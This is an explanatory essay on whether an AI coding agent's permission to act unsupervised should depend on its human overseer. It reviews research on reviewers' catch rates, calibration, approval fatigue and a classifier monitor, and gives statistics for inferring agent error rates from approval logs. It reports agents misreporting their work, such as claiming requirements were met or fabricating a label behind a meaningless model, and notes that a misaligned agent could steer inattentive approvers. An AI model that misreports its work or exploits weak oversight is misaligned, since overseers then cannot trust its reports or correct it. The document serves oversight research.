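# Should an AI agent's permission to act unsupervised depend on who oversees it?

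## What an autonomy grant is and where the overseer comes in

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as editing files, running commands, querying databases and placing orders. Every organisation that uses one must decide which actions a person has to approve beforehand and which the agent may take alone. An *autonomy grant* is permission for an agent to take a stated class of actions without a person approving each one. People discussing these grants usually start with how capable the agent is and how often it fails. They give less attention to who is responsible for the agent and whether the permission should change when someone else takes over that role.

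Suppose a company runs one coding agent for its whole engineering staff. A senior engineer, who wrote much of the billing code, has worked with the agent for a year. A newcomer joined three weeks ago. Both use the same model, with the same instructions, tools and access to the code. Both ask to give the agent a list of tasks in the evening, let it change code, run the tests and merge whatever passes, and then look at the result themselves in the morning. The company needs a reason whether it says yes to both or only to the senior engineer.

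The question already applies to commercial tools. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people kept clicking "approve" but stopped looking closely at what they approved. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. In this mode, the agent works for longer stretches without approval. Users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts anyway, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anyone can set a different default, but the initial setting depends on the plan, so a senior engineer and a newcomer on the same plan would start with the same one.

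The *overseer* is the person answerable for an agent's work, who may approve, monitor, interrupt or audit it. The overseer need not be the person who uses the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, which emergency clinicians use while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The paper also insists that oversight is deliberate, in that somebody has to appoint the overseer, train them and give them time for the job. In the coding company, the engineer who hands out the tasks is both user and overseer, quite possibly without anyone having assigned the overseer's role. An overseer who is judging a particular piece of work is a *reviewer*. One agent and one overseer make a *pair*, so the company, with one agent and two overseers, has two pairs.

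### Five levels, each named after the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a widely usable scale of autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without user involvement, and grades it by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
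| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The user controls everything, and the agent acts on its own suggestions only after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | The user edits the plan and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for expertise and preferences | The user comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no means of taking over |
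| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and comes to the user only when blocked, or for consequential actions | The user approves, rejects or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, including getting round obstacles | The user reads the activity log and has an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision because an agent's capability does not determine it. A strong agent is low on the scale if its developer makes it consult a person before each step, and a weak one can be high if its tasks are simple and well bounded. The overnight run that both engineers want is close to level 5, and requiring a person to sign off on every merge would bring it down to level 4.

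A level specifies what the user does, but not how well the user can do it. The essay touches on the user's ability in two places. At level 3, the agent has to know what expertise its user can contribute, so it may need a "training period" with that user before it is fully useful. At level 4, the danger is rubber-stamping, and the essay raises the question of how to stop a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

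Feng and colleagues also propose making the levels official through an *autonomy certificate*. This would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts, tools) and its operating environment. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will behave at the claimed level and no higher. A third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, runs private tests and issues the certificate. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it. The proposal doesn't list a new user as a reason to renew, so the senior engineer and the newcomer would work under the same certificate.

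The overseer still matters in the proposed test, though. In this test, which the essay calls an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a success threshold, a standby user gives it more help in each later round until it succeeds, and the least involvement that suffices determines the level. A standby user who knows the domain would presumably need fewer interventions than one who does not. The standby user can be a human or another AI agent, and the procedure sets no standard of skill for either.

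### Auditing, monitoring and steering

An overseer's skills are easier to see in a workplace. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They sort oversight by when it happens: steering before the agent starts, real-time monitoring while it runs, and post-hoc auditing after it finishes.

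In their auditing case, the agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds, then average across flies. The agent instead used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group mean, so the answer fell within tolerance and the team at first thought the run had succeeded. The error emerged only when people who knew why the per-fly averages matter reviewed the agent's steps.

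In the monitoring case, the overseer does a simple sanity check. The lead researcher looks at a plot of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. Someone who knows how flies walk can check this at a glance, but can miss an indexing error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame while the plot still looks right.

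Steering covers hard limits, such as which directories the agent may open, and guidance on how to do the task. The laboratory's team argued over how much of the method to include in the prompt. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, but the full prompt cost more to run. Because the team was testing the agent, a full prompt also risked revealing the solution.

When an agent runs unattended overnight, the engineer can steer it in the evening and audit it in the morning, but nobody monitors it in between. Oversight then depends more on steering and auditing, and in the laboratory both drew on knowledge of flies as much as knowledge of software. Passi and Singh make the general point that intervention is worth little unless the overseer also has adequate knowledge of the system, can see enough of what it does and has real control over it.

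Passi and Singh's main conclusion, however, is that builders and deployers should carry much of the burden that now falls on users, through better records, audit rights and review by teams. If they are right, a newcomer with good tools and a colleague to call might be a safer overseer than an expert left alone with a raw log. But they also ask deployers to identify the domain expertise needed to judge the agent's work, so the overseer's own knowledge still matters. Their evidence is a handful of close observations, which is strong evidence of how oversight fails but doesn't show how often.

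### Why the overseer matters if the agent acts alone

An autonomy grant lets an agent act without anyone approving each step, but the overseer's identity still matters, partly because the grant usually rests on a record of earlier, supervised work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate record for each class of action and cites one practitioner's starting policy, under which an agent qualifies for more autonomy once reviewers approve roughly 95% of its proposals without changes. That percentage depends on the reviewers' decisions, so a reviewer who lets errors through makes the agent's record look better. In the extreme case, approvals are pro forma and the work was not actually supervised. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that the agent then already has more autonomy than the policy states.

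The overseer is also the one who can still interrupt the agent or undo its work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which human operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. It makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for the reversal, and that could be a platform team rather than the engineer. Someone still has to notice that a merge made overnight needs reversing.

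An agent may adapt to the judgement of the person it works for. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a tool proposed by Shukla and colleagues, which learns guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback and adjusts when a coding agent seeks further input. After a few months, the senior engineer's agent and the newcomer's would stop to ask in different places, even though the company bought one product. The guidelines such a tool learns are only as good as the decisions behind them. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents admitted becoming less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers against reading repeated approvals as stable preferences. If a tool learned from careless approvals, the agent would carry those habits into unsupervised runs.

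### Catch rate, false alarm rate and calibration

All three roles depend on how well a person tells good work from bad. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats this as a signal detection problem. Psychologists apply signal detection theory to radar operators and others who must pick a signal out of noise.

Say the agent submits 200 changes and 20 contain errors. Its *error rate* before review, p, is 10%. The senior engineer rejects 15 of the 20 faulty changes, so the *catch rate* s, the share of errors that a reviewer detects, is 15/20, or 75%. The engineer also rejects 9 of the 180 correct changes, so the *false alarm rate* f, the share of correct actions that a reviewer rejects, is 9/180, or 5%.

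Neither number means much without the other. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% and is useless, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) objects to tests that score only the errors found: they reward suspicion. Signal detection theory separates the ability to discriminate, d′, from the leaning towards yes or no, c:

d′ = z(s) − z(f)  and  c = −½ [z(s) + z(f)]

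Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The senior engineer's d′ is about 2.3 and c is about 0.5, a mild leaning towards acceptance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same measures to AI overseers and gives the example of a 99% catch rate with a 58% false alarm rate. An overseer with those rates has a d′ of about 2.1, slightly worse than the engineer's. Its c is about −1.3, so it catches more than the engineer by rejecting more of everything.

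In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors a reviewer missed, so a company cannot calculate the reviewer's catch rate from its logs. The usual remedy is the *seeded error*, a known fault that someone deliberately adds to the work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes a version for live approvals, which uses harmless but materially wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. A few seeded errors are weak evidence of the catch rate. If a reviewer catches three out of three, the raw rate is 100%, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding a half to the errors caught and one to the total, which gives 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

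*Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often that person is right. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of 50 verdicts is well calibrated if 45 are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only 30 are. Calibration matters to a grant because a badly calibrated overseer does not know when to look again or call a colleague. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people checked an agent's code, which sometimes contained hidden defects. The share of defects that participants found and fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, yet in 79% of the failures the participant had rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The agent's own confidence is no substitute, since in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents that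 succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted success on 77%.

### Who could hold the permission

The company can base the overnight permission on the agent alone, so that both engineers may use it unattended if the agent's record is good enough. The Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is a current statement of this view. Because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, its principle on human oversight relaxes approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Bengio and colleagues tell developers to use data on the agent's performance to decide when to relax these requirements, and tell deployers to match their interventions to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity.

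*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) observes that practitioner and governance frameworks commonly expand an agent's autonomy after it has performed well. The paper objects to letting good performance raise the upper limit of an agent's authority without an outside check, such as an independent audit. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), the agent earns autonomy one skill at a time. Each promotion requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorization, but it is still tied to the agent's skill.

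Alternatively, the permission could apply only while a qualified person oversees the agent, as some permissions in aviation and medicine depend on who supervises. The company would set a standard, perhaps catching a minimum share of errors deliberately planted in billing code. The senior engineer would probably meet it right away, and the newcomer might need six months. Anyone who met the standard could run the agent overnight.

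The company could instead give the permission to a specific pair, this agent and this senior engineer, based on their record together. An equally experienced colleague from another team would first have to build a record with the agent, and the newcomer could start building one now. If the senior engineer resigned, the pair's permission would end that day. A permission tied to qualified oversight would pass to whoever else had qualified, and one that belonged to the agent alone would continue unchanged, with the newcomer reading the log in the morning.

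## How much overseers differ in catching an agent's errors

A rule that lets a senior engineer but not a newcomer leave the agent running overnight makes sense only if the two differ in how many of the agent's errors they catch, and if the company can tell beforehand who catches more. The company can easily find out people's job titles, years of experience, confidence and familiarity with AI tools. Researchers have compared most of these with how well people detect errors, and found that several barely predict it.

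### Silent defects in short programs

Dissanayake and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the engineers' morning audit. They gave 36 people, aged 19 to 35, six small Python tasks each, such as totalling members' charges or merging class timetables. A coding agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests did not detect. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the result, participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. A silent defect counted as caught only if the participant also fixed it.

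Participants caught 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. By self-rated Python skill, the 6 beginners caught 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the 7 advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups are small. At two silent defects per person, beginners caught 2 of 12 and advanced programmers 8 of 14. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% intervals overlap, running from about 5% to 45% for beginners and from about 33% to 79% for advanced programmers. The trend across all 36 people is slightly stronger evidence, since a trend this strong would appear about one time in 24 if skill made no difference. People who often delegated long tasks to AI were no more thorough and caught no more defects than people who rarely did.

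The particular defect mattered at least as much as the person looking for it.

| Task | The silent defect | Caught | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Back-to-back classes merge as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Members who attend several classes are missing from all but one | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | A machine keeps its first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
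| Waitlist | A member keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Tags | Duplicates that differ only in capital letters reappear | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Refunds have no effect on the total | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Catch rates varied more between kinds of fault, from 8% to 75%, than between beginners and advanced programmers. A catch rate therefore applies only to a particular person and kind of fault. A company that tested its engineers on missing refunds would badly overestimate their ability to spot boundary errors in a timetable. It couldn't use their confidence to detect the mistake, because confidence hardly varied from task to task.

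In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants checked the code beyond running the required tests. In 23 attempts the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 40 attempts they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those produced output that exposed the defect, though in five of the 35 the participant looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant. The billing defect, for instance, shows up when someone enters a charge and an equal refund and the total is not zero. An engineer who has dealt with refund complaints would probably think of that test quickly, which is one way knowing the billing code could matter more than knowing Python.

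Participants' opinions of their own work were a poor guide to its quality. They reported high confidence in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more informative, but only for comparing one task with another by the same person. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on average, on the task where they caught it. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than people who gave themselves low ratings. A company may therefore learn something when an overseer says they rushed a particular task, but it can't pick overseers by asking how careful they are.

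After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The catch rate then rose from 27.8% in the first round (10 of 36) to 51.4% in the second (18 of 35). Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but they aimed the checks better and more often understood what they found. Their mean confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Feedback may not explain the whole rise, because everyone had also had more practice by then, and one participant said that an earlier failure had suggested "a trap in the questions". Still, the rise within one session was more than half the gap between beginners and advanced programmers, so newcomers may not need years to catch up.

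Participants seem to have been more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, because the second group had only six people and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). If the result holds up, it is a concern for overnight runs, because people reviewing an agent that is usually right see few failures that would prompt them to check more closely.

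### Expertise on paper and expertise at work

Self-rated skill went with better detection in that experiment, but not in another with more than twice as many people. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge AI-written assertions, which here are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's output. Each person judged ten assertions, some correct and some incorrect. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. This catch rate of 49% and false alarm rate of 26% give a d′ of about 0.6, far below the hypothetical senior engineer's 2.3. For one faulty assertion, about the elements that two lists have in common, 90% of the people who saw it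 missed the error.

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted who judged well. This weakens the case for giving the permission to people because they are senior, but doesn't overturn it. Ten judgements per person measure ability only coarsely. The analysis was exploratory, and most participants already had moderate or better Python skills, which left less variation for expertise to explain. The tasks were also compact logic puzzles, so they couldn't show whether the billing engineer would judge better by knowing the business, such as what a refund should do.

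The same experiment gives a reason to be wary of the agent's own explanations. Plain-English comments beside the assertions did not improve judgement overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

Expertise is easier to see when people steer a whole piece of work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists use the same agent for half an hour on a task from a real hiring test. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that doesn't record who left. Without intervention, the agent made up the missing label from some of the data, then used the same data to predict it. The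 resulting model was over 90% accurate but meaningless. Eleven of the 20 finished notebooks had this flaw, although participants were told in the instructions that the label was missing.

Experts more often broke the problem into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and redirected it, while novices more often handed over the important decisions and then struggled to evaluate the results. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task, but their solutions were more likely to be invalid. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. The study had only 20 participants, so Ma and colleagues offer these findings as hypotheses. If they hold, and the company judges engineers by how much they get done with the agent, the person who checks least may look like the best candidate for an overnight run.

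### One dangerous command among many

A much larger experiment tested approvals of single actions. Anthropic published it in August 2026 as part of its case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. They recorded approvals but did not run the command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

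Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, an automated check for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester blocked a command that the classifier had approved. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier, so one cannot calculate d′. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which automated checks missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

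The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed, and they had no particular knowledge of which commands were out of place there. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. An engineer who had worked in the repository for a year might do much better than 13.6%, but we can't estimate how much better from this experiment.

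The test also doesn't show how much people differ in noticing dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report individual differences, and could hardly have measured them with one dangerous command per tester. The total would be the same whether every tester had a 13.6% chance of noticing or about one in seven always noticed and the rest never did. In the second case, the company should find the people who always notice and put them in charge of approvals, but in the first, looking for them would be a waste of time.

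Anthropic reports that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This ratio, about 3.4 to 1, is close to the ratio between advanced programmers and beginners in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Still, if fatigue explains even half of the decline, an expert at the end of a long session could be a worse reviewer than a beginner at the start of one.

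The 13.6% may also be specific to this kind of approval. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Users often reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. But the gap suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can argue with than with repeated requests to run shell commands.

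The classifier checks for harm. A function that ignores refunds destroys nothing and stays within the user's environment, so somebody still has to find the mistake. For that kind of error, the classifier's 89% is weak evidence about whether it matters who the overseer is.

### Whether a better display makes up for a weaker overseer

Passi and Singh want overseers to have better records of what an agent did, and a good display of those records might make up for a newcomer's inexperience. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to build such a display for a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

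In the opening study, participants used the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants' checks of the agent's work ranged from a quick glance at the result to a thorough review. One participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway.

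The researchers then tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the steps, recognising only 39% of wrong answers, compared with 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between types of summary, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

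For the last study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence for each. Participants who correctly recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but with only 12 participants this difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64 under the old display. The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own account and so also appeared beside requirements it wrongly reported as met.

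A good display can save a skilled reviewer time. There is little evidence so far that it turns a weak reviewer into a skilled one, and it may make weak reviewers harder to recognise by making all reviewers more confident.

### Accuracy, calibration and the gain from AI advice

Overconfidence appears in all of these studies, so people who judge their own reliability well might make better overseers. Economists have studied the related question of who improves most when an AI offers advice and the person decides.

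In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026), Caplin, Deming and colleagues showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Some participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI outperformed 94% of people working alone, and participants knew that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

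A participant's accuracy is the share of photographs for which the stated probability falls on the right side of 50%. Confidence is the probability that the participant gives to the chosen answer, so someone who puts the chance of "over 21" at 30% is 70% confident in "under 21". The calibration score, C, compares the averages of the two:

C = −|average confidence − accuracy|

The best possible score is zero. A person who is 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time scores −0.15. Swapping the two percentages gives the same score, because the formula treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

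Caplin and colleagues found that AI advice raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a base of 65.5%. In a regression that included both people's accuracy without advice and their calibration, the gain was 2.2 points smaller for people who were one standard deviation more accurate and 1.4 points larger for people who were one standard deviation better calibrated.

Less accurate people gain more from the AI's advice because they make more mistakes for it to correct. But they benefit only if they follow the advice when it is better than their own judgement, which depends on how well calibrated their confidence is. Overconfident participants lost out mainly on photographs where the AI was right, because they stuck to their own answer, while underconfident ones lost out mainly where the AI was wrong, because they gave up a correct answer. People who were bad at the task and knew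 it gained the most, nearly 10 points. However, people who are bad at the task also tend to be badly calibrated, and 79.5% of participants working alone were overconfident.

Guessing ages from photographs is not a profession. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same measures to 227 radiologists who had assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions in an earlier experiment. An assessment was right if it agreed with a panel of five experts. For each X-ray, Martin calculated the radiologist's accuracy and calibration from that person's unaided work on all the other patients. The regression, with both traits in standard deviations and the improvement in percentage points, came out as

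improvement = constant − 0.685 × accuracy + 0.493 × calibration,

plus adjustments for the three designs of the experiment. Both coefficients are statistically significant (p = 0.005 and p = 0.026). They are small in absolute terms, because radiologists were right about 90% of the time anyway and AI advice added only 0.52 points on average. Next to that average gain, however, they are large. For a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above average in calibration, the equation predicts a gain of about 1.7 points. For the opposite profile it predicts a loss of about 0.7.

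Neither trait predicts much alone. In a regression on accuracy without calibration, the coefficient shrinks to −0.339 and just misses significance (p = 0.052). With calibration alone, Martin reports a coefficient of −0.009. Accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated, and the two traits' coefficients have opposite signs when both are in the regression, so leaving one out shrinks the other. If r is the correlation between the traits, the accuracy-only coefficient should be about −0.685 + 0.493r, and −0.339 corresponds to an r of roughly 0.7. The calibration-only coefficient should then be 0.493 − 0.685 × 0.7, or about 0.01, which is close to the reported value. With a correlation that high, few radiologists have either of the extreme profiles.

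Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had already analysed 140 of the participants in the same experiment and found no consistent predictor of who benefits. They tested years of experience, specialism in chest radiology, experience with AI tools and unaided diagnostic error. They also showed how easily a false link between skill and improvement can appear. A radiologist who happens to misread one X-ray looks both less skilled and more improved by the AI. The researchers found a strong relationship when they measured skill and improvement on the same patients, but it was no longer significant when they used separate patients.

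The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yu and colleagues examined unaided performance without accounting for the gap between confidence and accuracy, and Martin's result for accuracy alone isn't significant either. Yu and colleagues also measured performance by the distance between the radiologist's stated probability and the experts', whereas Martin counted right and wrong diagnoses. Martin's sample had 87 more radiologists. When Martin repeated the joint regression on a subsample of 140, meant to approximate Yu and colleagues' sample, both coefficients kept their signs but neither was significant. A different standard measure of calibration also gave a positive but non-significant result. Martin, who co-authored the paper by Caplin and colleagues, did not preregister the analysis. The calibration effect among professionals is plausible but needs to be tested in a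 new experiment.

### Taking advice and policing an agent

None of this measures oversight of an agent. In the experiments on advice, the person can form their own opinion about a case, and the AI adds a number. An overseer has to notice that something is wrong with finished work or a proposed action, often without an independent answer to compare it with. Caplin and colleagues found that less able people gain most from AI, but they gain by deferring to a system that is better than they are. An overseer is needed for the cases where deferring is wrong, so the finding doesn't support having a newcomer run the agent overnight.

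The radiology data offer limited evidence of what happens on those occasions. The radiologists' own error grew by about 17 points when the AI's probability was off by more than 80 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and fell by 0.7 points when the AI was off by less than 20. Even trained specialists had trouble telling good predictions from very bad ones. Such extreme AI errors were rare, at 371 of well over 100,000 assessments, and Yu and colleagues caution against inferring a psychological mechanism from the pattern.

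When deciding how much autonomy to grant an agent, how well its overseer performs matters more than how much they improve, and the radiology evidence is more helpful on performance. In most of the 15 diagnostic tasks, radiologists who made smaller errors without AI also made smaller errors with it. Although all of them were qualified to read X-rays, their sensitivity without AI (the share of real findings they detected) ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%, with the middle half of the group falling within about 15 points. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), which pools earlier studies, suggests a similar pattern by seniority.

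In that analysis of fracture diagnosis, junior clinicians working with AI did worse than senior ones once the researchers adjusted for the type of scan, though the difference was not significant before the adjustment.

### Testing a would-be overseer

The best qualification for the company to require of an overseer is therefore tested skill in the work that the agent will do. The evidence for this is partly indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues relied on self-ratings, and none of these experiments first tested programmers on a task and then counted how many of an agent's errors they caught in it. Yu and colleagues came closest, finding that measured skill carried over to work with AI. Hours of AI use are a much weaker qualification, since they did not predict how many defects people caught, how many assertions they judged correctly, or how much they benefited from advice. Confidence is also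 a poor guide, because people were about as sure when they missed errors as when they caught them.

A test of overseers could have two parts, one without the AI and one with it. Ma and colleagues had participants improve a flawed plan and evaluate a finished analysis without AI, which separates the person's judgement from the agent's help. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist with the AI system itself, on cases like those in the clinic. For the billing code, the overseer would review the agent's real changes, some with errors added on purpose and enough of them correct to reveal a reviewer who rejects everything. Some of the errors should come late in a long session.

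A test with more seeded errors gives a more precise estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 5 out of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 24% to 76%. With 20 out of 40, the range narrows to about 35% to 65%. Even a long test is artificial, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in most controlled research on oversight. People who know they are looking for seeded errors will probably look harder than they do in ordinary work. The result also applies only to the kind of work tested. An engineer who finds the missing refunds has qualified to oversee billing work, and should take another test before leaving the agent alone overnight with the timetable code.

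## What a record of approvals shows about an agent

Suppose a company logs every change its coding agent proposes and whether an engineer approved it. Of 1,000 proposed changes, engineers rejected 20, or 2%. That rate depends on the reviewers as well as the agent, because engineers reject some correct changes and approve some faulty ones. The share of the agent's changes that are faulty may be higher or lower than 2%.

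### From rejections to errors

The rejection rate r adds the errors that the reviewer catches to the correct actions that the reviewer rejects. With error rate p, catch rate s and false alarm rate f, it is

r = ps + (1 − p)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives r − f = p(s − f), so

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Wrong actions that the reviewer approves make up a share p(1 − s) of all actions.

The correction comes from medical screening. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and explained how to adjust it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to AI models that grade other models' answers. In an approval log, a rejection corresponds to a positive test.

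Suppose reviewers reject 2% of all the agent's actions, including 0.5% of its correct ones. If they catch 90% of errors, the agent's error rate is about 1.7%, or (0.02 − 0.005)/(0.90 − 0.005), and uncaught errors make up 0.17% of all actions. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, the same rejection rate means that the agent's error rate is about 11.5% and uncaught errors make up 9.9% of all actions. If the company grants more autonomy once reviewers approve 95% of proposals, an agent that just qualifies has an error rate of about 5% if its reviewers catch 90% of errors and about 34% if they catch 13.6%.

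The false alarm rate, f, also matters, and companies rarely measure it. It has to include every rejection of a correct action, even when the engineer just changed their mind. If f is 1.5% instead of 0.5%, the estimated error rate falls from 1.7% to about 0.6% with the better reviewers, and from 11.5% to about 4% with the worse ones. When r is lower than f, the formula gives a negative error rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, which it has to do whenever its own classifier flags fewer than 3.2% of cases. When s is close to f, the reviewer rejects good and bad work about equally often, so the log contains almost no information about the agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its margin of error can widen sharply.

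### A log with no rejections

Suppose the log has no rejections at all and the reviewer never rejects correct work. An action then avoids rejection with probability 1 − ps, and n actions in a row do so with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

p ≤ 3 / (ns)

After 300 actions without a rejection, the agent's error rate could be as high as 1.1% if the reviewer catches 90% of errors, or 7.4% if the reviewer catches 13.6%.

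*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the perfect-reviewer version of this rule to calculate how many drafts must be checked to justify stopping. In one example, an error takes ten hours to deal with later, and checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below this threshold takes 352 checked drafts with no errors found. The number rises to about 390 if the checker catches 90% of errors, and to about 2,600 if the checker catches 13.6%.

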